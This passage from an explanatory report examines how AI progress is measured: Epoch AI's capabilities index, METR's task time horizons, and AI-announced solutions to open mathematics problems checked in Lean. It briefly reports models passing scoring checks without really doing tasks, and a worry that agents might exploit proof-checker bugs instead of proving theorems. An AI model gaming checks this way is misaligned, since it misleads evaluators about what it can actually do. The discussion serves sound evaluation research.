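Separate scores for mathematics and software cast doubt on that second condition. Lee reports that Astra launched with a record 170 for mathematics, but its 164 for software was below Fable 5.1's 167. A mathematics score of 170 means that the model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a model with a general score of 170 would be expected to. To get a score for a field, a model must achieve between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that field. Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 would be too high to count.

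A single ability score can't represent this split. Since all the slopes are positive, the formula gives the model with the higher θ a higher expected score on every benchmark. It can't produce both Astra's lead in mathematics and Fable 5.1's lead in software, so one of them has to count as noise in the fit. This simplification is tolerable for models that resemble one another, but it would fail badly for a ranking that included people. Most people find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy and PhD-level science questions nearly impossible, while many models have shown the opposite pattern.

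Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score on its general index despite being very capable in its field. It publishes a separate cybersecurity index, with tests that the general one leaves out. Developers can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, or report only flattering results. Epoch AI's own tests and independent leaderboards reduce the problem of selective reporting, since their results are published whatever the outcome, but they do less about tuning.

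### Whether progress has accelerated

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated capabilities rose in a roughly straight line over time, although the fit did not use release dates. Epoch AI later found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before, with the speedup beginning in April 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more strictly in April, using four measures. Two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI built the other two with the two-parameter formula, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

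It fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest-growing was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. The others included a line that could bend once, several smooth upward curves, and a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI released the first in September 2024.

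A flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better than a straight line, even when the extra bends fit only noise. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves for the ECI by how well they predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024, compared the forecast with what came later, then added one more data point and repeated this. It had decided beforehand to rank the curves by their average error over the following six months.

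On three of the four measures, the pair of lines predicted the results best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others had. A single straight line best predicted the fourth, WeirdML V2. Epoch AI suggests that this is because developers haven't trained models for such restricted conditions, but it also had only about a year of WeirdML V2 results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. The study is good evidence of faster progress in those fields, but weak evidence about progress in others, such as legal advice.

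A one-time jump in scores can look like a faster trend when there is little data. If scores rise by 6 points a year for two years, with an additional 5-point jump in the middle, the total gain is 17 points, or 8.5 a year. Progress then appears to have sped up by 40%, although the pace was the same before and after the jump. Only the slope among later models can distinguish the two, and soon after a jump there are few such models. A smooth accelerating curve may also fit the data equally well for a while. In the April study, several such curves fit individual measures nearly as well as the pair of lines did, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate.

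By September 2026, Epoch AI had data on 13 record-setting reasoning models and estimated that their scores rose 14 points a year, compared with 6 for earlier models. The trend lines for the two groups are nearly 5 points apart in September 2024, which reflects an initial jump in scores. By June 2026, the line for reasoning models was about 18 points above the extended line for earlier models, so most of the difference came from the steeper slope.

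The same question arose on 9 November with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. The September trend predicted a record of about 168 by that date, with a 90% interval of roughly 164 to 174, so the score was at the top of the range and about five months ahead of the trend. The change in scoring method makes the comparison slightly uneven. Bogaart and colleagues rightly call the score "just one data point". If the next few records stay about 6 points above the old trend line, Fable 5.2 was a one-time jump, and if they rise further above it, the pace has changed. Anthropic also tracks its models on its own version of the index, with more frequent data than the public has.

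### Whether equal steps on the scale are equal gains

All these comparisons of pace assume that a point represents the same improvement everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI says that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But there is a strong argument that neither the ECI nor any other current capability measure has equal intervals.

The argument starts from the choice of σ, the logistic curve. At slope 1, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as one unit of ability, and so does a rise from 73% to 88%. Those steps are equal because of the curve, not because of the models' results. Someone could define a different score, φ = 2^((θ − 130)/5), which doubles with every 5 ECI points, and rewrite the formula to match. It would predict the same result for every model on every benchmark, so no benchmark result can show which scale is right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would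 then have a score of 1, GPT-5 would have 16 and Fable 5.2 about 450. The advance from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2 is 1.2 times as large as the one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 on the ECI, but about 29 times as large on the new scale.

When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. The ECI's linear rise and the time horizon's exponential growth may therefore reflect the same progress measured on different scales.

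An extra point on the ECI's logistic scale multiplies the odds of success by different factors on different benchmarks, because their slopes differ. Ten points multiply the odds by about 2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI. If the slopes were equal, each point would multiply the odds by the same factor on every benchmark, and a defender of the ECI could say that the scale has a natural meaning. Even then, it would measure the odds of answering benchmark questions, which is not the same as skill in mathematics or engineering.

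Other measures have the same weakness. Ratings from head-to-head contests translate precisely into odds of winning, but a model that beats another in 999 of 1,000 programming contests isn't a thousand times better at programming. Task length is measured in hours, but the time people need tends to grow steeply as problems get harder, so a doubling in task length may reflect only a modest gain in ability.

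The acceleration itself may also partly reflect steeper benchmarks. People design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, and around 2024 they produced many new ones in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. By one estimate, benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes averaging about 1.5 times those of earlier ones. The formula corrects for this only if it estimates the slopes correctly and every benchmark really follows a logistic curve. If a benchmark's true slope is 0.2 and the fit uses 0.1, a rise from 50% to 88% looks like a gain of 20 points instead of 10. The mathematics index and METR's tasks may have a similar flaw, in which case the agreement between the three measures isn't independent confirmation. WeirdML's shallow slope is consistent with this explanation, but also with Epoch AI's own explanations.

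Researchers could test some of this by refitting the index with other curves, or by scoring each model only on benchmarks older than the model, and checking whether the 2024 bend remains. Other reasonable curves would probably change individual scores but not the broad ranking or the long-term rise. A sudden bend is also harder to dismiss than a gradual one, because smoothly rescaling the index can't create a sharp change in slope. An abrupt change in how the index measures capability at about the same time could, and the wave of new benchmarks is a plausible cause. The acceleration is therefore probable but not established, and "two to three times as fast" is a more reliable description of the index than of AI capability itself.

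The objection does not affect rankings, at least where the gap is larger than the margin of error, because stretching or squeezing the scale leaves the order of the models unchanged. Nor does it affect lags measured in months, such as the time open-weight models take to match earlier leaders, since they depend only on when one model first equalled another. It does affect comparisons of how large two advances were. Fable 5.2 scored 5 points higher than Astra, and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 5 points higher than GPT-5, but the index cannot show whether the two advances were equally large.

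## The length of tasks that AI can complete

A score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has no natural unit, so an employer or a legislator can't tell what a 5-point gain means in practice. METR instead measures ability in human working time. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%.

### How METR measures a time horizon

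METR measures a task's length by how long people take to complete it. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. A program scores the results, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If three people succeed in 30 minutes, one hour and two hours, the task counts as one hour long, whereas the ordinary average would be 70 minutes.

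METR's January 2026 suite has 228 tasks, and people usually made about four attempts at each. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded. An expert set the length of those tasks.

Next, METR runs the model six times on every task, in a harness that gives it tools and limits its tokens and time. Reviewers look for runs in which the model passed the scoring program's checks without really doing the task, and correct those runs' scores.

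METR then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. If t is the task's length in minutes and p is the probability that the model succeeds, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

This is the logistic curve from the previous section, with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, or log-odds. Each model has its own fitted α and β. Doubling the task's length lowers the log-odds by β.

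At a 50% chance of success, the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. At 80%, the odds are 4 to 1 and their natural logarithm is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β) minutes.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted GPT-5's first published horizons at the time as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply that β is about 0.57. On the same curve, GPT-5 has a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one, and its 99% horizon is about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

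A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not, as people often assume, how long a model can work alone. METR reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, not as a thousand-hour task, because many people could divide them up. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who has followed the earlier ones.

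The 50% success rate is also easy to misread, because it describes a group of tasks rather than repeated attempts at one task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of all sets of repeated runs, every run had the same result, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if each run were an independent draw from the fitted curve. If a model fails a two-hour task, the user therefore can't assume that a second attempt has a 50% chance of success.

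### From minutes to a working week

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and applied it to 13 models from 2019 to 2025. The 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. The 80% horizons were roughly one-fifth as long as the 50% horizons.

| Model | 50% horizon, original tasks | 50% horizon, later tasks | 95% interval for the later figure |
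|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| o3 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | none given | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |
| GPT-6 Astra | none given | about a working week | none given |

The later figures for the first four models come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, although the model hadn't changed, and the first GPT-4's fell by 35%.

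Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models make the trend steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time is 165 days on the original tasks and 131 on the larger suite. For models released since 2024, it is 109 days on the original tasks and 89 on the larger suite. The seven-month figure still holds for the whole period since 2019, so a doubling time means little without its starting date. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The two suites share 155 tasks, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out, so their broad agreement isn't an independent replication.

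METR changed its testing software at the same time. On the original tasks, the switch lowered o3's horizon from 94 minutes to 78 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. Both changes are well within the margins of error, and on the new tasks the old and new software gave almost identical results for the three models METR compared.

The wide margins of error are the bigger problem. On the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a range quoted in the discussion of shash42's *How to game the METR plot* (2025). The extra long tasks narrowed that interval, but the one for Opus 4.6 was wide again, from 5.3 to 66 hours.

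A tester needs many tasks that a model fails, and many that it passes, to find where its success curve crosses 50%. Opus 4.6 passed nearly all the short tasks, so its estimate depended on only 31 long ones. If those tasks alone determined the estimate, and the curve had GPT-5's slope, three more successes would raise the success rate on them from about 50% to 60% and lengthen the estimated horizon by a factor of about 1.6. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31, so most of the task lengths in that group were estimates.

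Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives much the same explanation and doesn't take the 12 hours literally, but the result still made her January forecast for the end of 2026 look too low. The lower end of the interval is more useful than the middle. Even 5.3 hours is more than METR's first estimate for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months earlier.

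The choice of statistical method also began to matter more. In a March note on its modelling, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in the curve-fitting had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. The January figures in the table predate that correction and the Opus 4.6 figure comes after it, so the increase between the last two Claude models was, if anything, larger than the table shows.

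In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) suggested that the chart might soon be obsolete. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Several newer models, including GPT-5.5, had no published horizon at that point. METR has limited staff and warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

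### Longer tasks, and tasks that need judgement

METR responded to saturation on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested public models on abilities that matter for automating AI research. METR had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) two weeks earlier.

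METR's old suite lacked long enough tasks, so the new one includes some that would take people far longer. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This is close to the pace METR had already measured for models since 2023. However, most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. This was probably unavoidable, because timing people on such long tasks is expensive.

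METR also added open-ended tasks, where no program can check the answer. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments, and METR compared their performance with people's. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that models did worse than people on the philosophy task.

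METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The newer rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can meet the bar without being one a METR researcher would want to use at work.

The contrast with software is plausible, because training by trial and error is harder when no program can mark the attempts. The judgement tasks are few, though, and their scores depend on human opinion. They show that models were still weak at two particular jobs in late 2026, but not how fast judgement is improving compared with coding. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who was about to join UC Berkeley, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

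### What a doubling time does to a forecast

If a horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/d) in m months. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the frontier horizon would double 2.5 times in the nine months to November, reaching about 68 hours. With a doubling time of seven months, it would reach about 29 hours.

Astra's result is a rough check on these figures. OpenAI announced Astra about seven months after Opus 4.6 appeared, by which time the faster rate gives 46 hours and the slower one 24. Astra's result, a working week of 40 hours, is much closer to the faster prediction. The check is rough because METR had changed the tasks and the starting figure of 12 hours is very uncertain. Across the whole of Opus 4.6's interval, the faster rate gives anything from 30 to 373 hours by November.

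Such large errors affect forecasts of dates less. A tenfold error is about 3.3 doublings, or 23 months at the old rate. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its summary of the original paper, made the same argument and put the effect on forecasts at about two years. At 3.6 months per doubling, the same error moves the date by only one year. The growth rate matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. If the best models had a 40-hour horizon, those released a year later would reach ten working weeks if the faster rate continued, and a little over three if the slower one returned.

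The past data can't show whether either rate will continue. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four reasonable models of progress to the January data. All four matched the data about equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly.

METR justifies its straight line on a logarithmic scale by noting that, in the 2025 paper, an exponential trend fitted the data much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. It rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowdown, and without a slowdown, a tiny change in the data can move the curve's predicted ceiling enormously. These are good reasons for describing past growth as exponential but weaker reasons for expecting exponential growth in 2028, especially since the paper's comparison of trends covered only models up to March 2025.

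### Errors in the human times

METR treats each task's human time as exact, even when it comes from a handful of people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis in late November and included the uncertainty in those times, which widened the models' intervals by 14%. A systematic error in the times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon might be 5 hours or 28.

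Estimates of task length also depend on whether they include failed human attempts. Averaging only the successes leaves out people who worked for hours and gave up, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failures, horizons rose by 28 to 47%. METR suspects an error in the opposite direction, because its contractors are new to each task and probably take longer than an expert who does similar work every day.

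The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. This is expected if the errors are about the same at all task lengths, because doubling every human time doubles every horizon without changing the growth rate. An error that grows with task length would change the rate. Such an error could arise if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility that ErnestScribbler raises and the public data can't rule out. In that case, an average professional would need longer on those tasks than METR recorded, recent models' horizons would be too low compared with older ones, and progress would have been faster than the chart shows.

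Nguyen and Fithian tested a different assumption of METR's formula, that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced the straight line this implies with a flexible curve, shared by all 26 AI systems in their data, and checked how well it predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. Their estimates did better than their baseline on all 12 measures of accuracy. The baseline was a version of METR's formula with one slope for all systems.

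The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may explain part of the rapid growth in horizons between GPT-4 and the models of early 2025.

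The correction has little effect on the strongest models, whose horizons are nearly the same under all the formulas. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it to hours, the rescaled results were almost identical to METR's published horizons. So METR's chart is a good record of which systems did better on these tasks and by roughly how much, even where the hours are wrong.

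Nguyen and Fithian's finding is a bigger problem for the new, longer tasks. They found that difficulty barely rises with human time between 2 and 30 minutes. If the same happens between 20 and 200 hours, a model could seem to progress from tasks that take days to tasks that take weeks without becoming much better, and METR's formula cannot detect this. Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting every task's estimated difficulty against its human time, which would show a new flat stretch if there were enough long tasks.

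The 80% horizons are less reliable than the 50% ones. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) explains that its formula has only two parameters, too few to fit the top and bottom of the curve separately. If a new model starts to solve some very long tasks while doing no worse on short ones, the fitted curve flattens, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model has improved. Moss argues that the published 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude.

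### Test tasks and real jobs

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, an essay in Transformer, argues that the chart's tasks are too unlike real jobs to support the inference many readers draw from it, that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

METR's own ratings support the description of the tasks. It scores each one on 16 kinds of "messiness", and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an average of 3.2 out of 16, with no task above 8. The tasks have a clear scope, need little outside context and come with an automatic scorer, none of which is true when an employee is asked to "sort out the billing system".

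METR concedes most of this. Its two-hour task is one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelancer with no knowledge of the project, and a colleague who knows the project may need much less time. It found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score. In its 2025 summary, it noted that models couldn't yet reliably do even the job of a remote executive assistant. It has since turned to judgement tasks and to trials with working software developers.

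METR defends the trend. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other benchmarks and found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, contest mathematics and software, doubling every two to six months. *WeirdML time horizons* found a doubling time of about five months on another set of coding tasks.

Witkin replied on Transformer's site that these benchmarks share METR's faults: many of their human times are guesses, their tasks are equally artificial, and developers train models heavily for all of them. This is a fair objection to treating the benchmarks as independent evidence. A language model estimated the human times for WeirdML, for example. In some fields, the time a task takes humans is also a poor guide to its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian point to METR's own attempt with video-understanding tasks, where human time had little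 relation to whether AI succeeded. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

By November 2026, figures from inside AI companies were available to compare with METR's chart. OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks set by its employees than on METR's original suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real research tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time. The estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, and Naam found that the gap was growing.

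METR didn't measure those longer horizons. Naam relied on an extrapolation that converts Epoch Capabilities Index scores into hours, and compared the results at an 80% success rate, where METR's formula is least trustworthy. Another problem, which Naam acknowledges, is that some tasks are impossible. Suppose 15% of the tasks employees hand over fail whatever their length, because the request is unclear or the model lacks access to something it needs. To succeed on 80% of all the tasks, the model then has to succeed on 94% of the others. On GPT-5's original curve, this alone would cut the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to less than 5, but the 50% horizon only from 137 minutes to about 88.

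A comparison at 50% would therefore probably show a smaller gap. The gap is unlikely to disappear, because METR's results on messy tasks and OpenAI's results on its employees' tasks also suggest a gap. For an employer, an AI horizon of one working week refers to self-contained programming jobs with an automatic test at the end that would take a capable newcomer a week. The model would be expected to fail about half of them.

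## Announced solutions to open problems in mathematics

METR's time horizons are averages over a fixed set of tasks, whereas an announcement that AI has solved an open problem in mathematics is evidence that it has succeeded at least once. Such an announcement is worthless as evidence if the problem was not actually open, which is essentially why an OpenAI announcement of October 2025 failed.

### Problems that already had solutions

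The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems in papers and letters. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a public website. Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote in October 2025 that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had found older papers containing the solutions. Bloom pointed out that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and Weil withdrew the claim. Finding the papers was useful, and it was evidence that GPT-5 could search the literature well, but not that it could prove theorems.

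According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Bloom's site moved 111 problems from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, and mathematicians had solved some of those years earlier. That winter, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two AI enthusiasts in their early twenties, also mistook a solved problem for an open one. On Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof of Problem 333, which he presented as the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own. Within hours, another user found that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper. Barreto then formally asked everyone on the site to put more effort into literature searches.

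Barreto and Price produced a solution to Problem 728 in early January 2026. Nobody could find an earlier one, and Barreto used a separate AI tool to check the logic. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, started a public list of AI contributions to Erdős problems. The list separates new solutions from those later found to have a precedent, and from cases where AI only found an earlier paper containing the solution.

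These distinctions change the totals a good deal. In January, a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. The team reported four new solutions and nine old ones that people had forgotten. Without a literature check, it might have announced all thirteen as new. In May, a second DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 problems, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem. Few announcements at the time included the number of failures.

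### The main results of 2026

The first historically important result came on 20 May. The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than n, but an internal OpenAI model found arrangements with more pairs than the conjecture allows. The mathematician Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a top journal "without any hesitation".

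| Date | Result | Model | Human part | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Unit distance conjecture is false | Internal OpenAI model, unreleased | Mathematicians wrote a streamlined version of the proof | Human experts |
| 19 July | Jacobian conjecture is false in three dimensions | Claude Fable 5, released | Levent Alpöge used the model and presented the result | Direct calculation |
| 1 August | New results on ten long-standing problems | Internal version of GPT-6 Astra, before its release | People prepared the manuscripts with the model | Lean |
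| 8 September | Navier–Stokes equations can blow up under a smooth outside force | Internal OpenAI model, unreleased | Disputed | Formal proof |
| 6 October | 372 results on open problems | Internal OpenAI model, unreleased | Usually one prompt per problem | Complete Lean proofs for 42% |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis is true | Internal Claude models, unreleased | Alpöge worked with the models | Lean, with several independent checkers |
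| 24 November | Exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4 | OpenAI model | OpenAI presented the proof as AI-generated | Lean; outsiders also re-proved the faster method |
| 2 December | Invariant subspace problem has a negative answer | Internal Anthropic model, unreleased | Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument | Formal proof |

The table omits many other results. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge lists two more conjectures, one of them 153 years old, that individuals reported to be false in the last days of July.

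Some of these results are much easier to check than others. The Jacobian conjecture states that if a polynomial map stretches volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. Adamczewski and Bloom note that Alpöge presented an explicit counterexample. A reader with algebra software can compute the stretching factor and confirm that the map sends two different points to the same place, without knowing how the model found it.

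The last two rows are harder. Andreas Maier (November 2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that multiplying two very large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations, and no fewer. Decades of human work had brought the exponent down from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to end at 2. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller closed subspace into itself. An Anthropic model built an operator that doesn't, according to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026), in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*

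The column on human work is the least certain. Epoch AI counts a problem as solved by AI only if the core ideas clearly came from AI. It did not count one solution because an author said it would probably be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI reasoning.

The dispute over credit for the proof about Navier–Stokes, the equations of fluid flow, is about whether the central idea came from people or from AI. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's recent prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced its model. The proof is correct in either case. But if the central idea came from people, the result is evidence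 that AI can carry out a very long argument and weaker evidence that it can find one. Buckmaster and Alpöge have since released their own heavily AI-assisted proof, which shows that solutions can blow up without any outside force.

### What a Lean check establishes

Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people increasingly post papers of 100 to 200 pages that AI wrote and checked, and that no human has read or will read. Formal proofs offer a solution. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

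Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and Mathlib is its shared library of definitions and theorems. A small program called the kernel checks every step. If it accepts a proof, the theorem follows from Lean's axioms unless the kernel has a bug, so readers don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. AI systems can also translate existing proofs into Lean. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model did this for Fermat's Last Theorem in September, completing a 20-year-old list of 100 theorems to formalize.

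Lean's kernel checks the proof of a formal statement, but not whether that statement matches the announced theorem. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathlib's general definition of a prime, applied to the integers, counts −3 as prime. A formal version that used this definition over the integers would accept 10 = 13 + (−3), so a valid proof of that version would leave the conjecture open.

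The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis has had the most thorough check so far. The hypothesis states that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spread out, lie on a single line. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, with a four-page note but no paper.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, after going through four checks:

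1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was part of Mathlib, and experts in number theory had examined it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it without errors.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent programs compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it, working from an exported file that could not run any malicious code hidden in the original.

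A further test checks for gaps by listing the axioms a proof depends on. Lean lets authors mark a missing step with the word "sorry" and carry on, but the gap then appears as an extra axiom. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Using several checkers became more important in 2026, when AI models turned out to be very good at finding bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a short spike of bugs in Lean's kernel and in rival checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless asked to, but still wrote a new checker, con-leche. It comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. Con-leche was among the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

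OpenAI's October results had received much less scrutiny. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warned in mid-November that nobody had systematically done the necessary tests on them. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes that post's count of 290 results with Lean code, of which about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader could wrongly assume that a result released with Lean code had been proved in Lean.

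### OpenAI's 372 results in numbers

Of the announcements, the October release comes closest to giving a success rate, because OpenAI published the approximate number of problems it had tried. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) went through the release's 722 papers within four days. The numbers below are calculated from their percentages.

| | Number | Share of the 372 | Share of about 4,000 problems posed |
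|---|---|---|---|
| Results published | 372 | 100% | 9.3% |
| Problems fully solved | about 234 | 63% | 5.9% |
| Special cases only | about 100 | 27% | 2.5% |
| Complete Lean proofs | about 156 | 42% | 3.9% |
| Counterexamples | 78 | 21% | 2.0% |

The headline figure of 372 solved problems is too generous, but a failure rate of about 94% sounds too harsh for problems that had defeated specialists. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it chose the 4,000 problems. If it left out those that looked hopeless, the success rate for open problems in general would be lower. Tao has criticised evidence of this kind because it was not gathered under controlled conditions.

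The earlier announcements contain even less information. OpenAI said nothing about failures when it published its ten results in August, as the programmer Willison (2026) immediately noticed. Understanding AI, another newsletter, guessed that the model had solved at most 1 to 5% of the conjectures OpenAI tried. That guess seems reasonable given October's figures.

The costs are low but uncertain. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues convert very roughly into $100 to $1,000. That figure excludes failed attempts. If each of the 4,000 attempts cost as much as a successful one, OpenAI spent $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 for each problem fully solved. Failed attempts may well have run longer, which would raise the cost.

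Even at the upper end, this would be cheap compared with a mathematician's annual salary. It is also far cheaper than the Navier–Stokes proof. That proof took 10,000 agents and millions of dollars, while almost all of the October results came from one agent and one prompt, according to Scientific American, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* gives a total of roughly $2,000 in tokens for the August results. Willison read this as $2,000 per problem, but OpenAI's wording points to $2,000 for all of them together.

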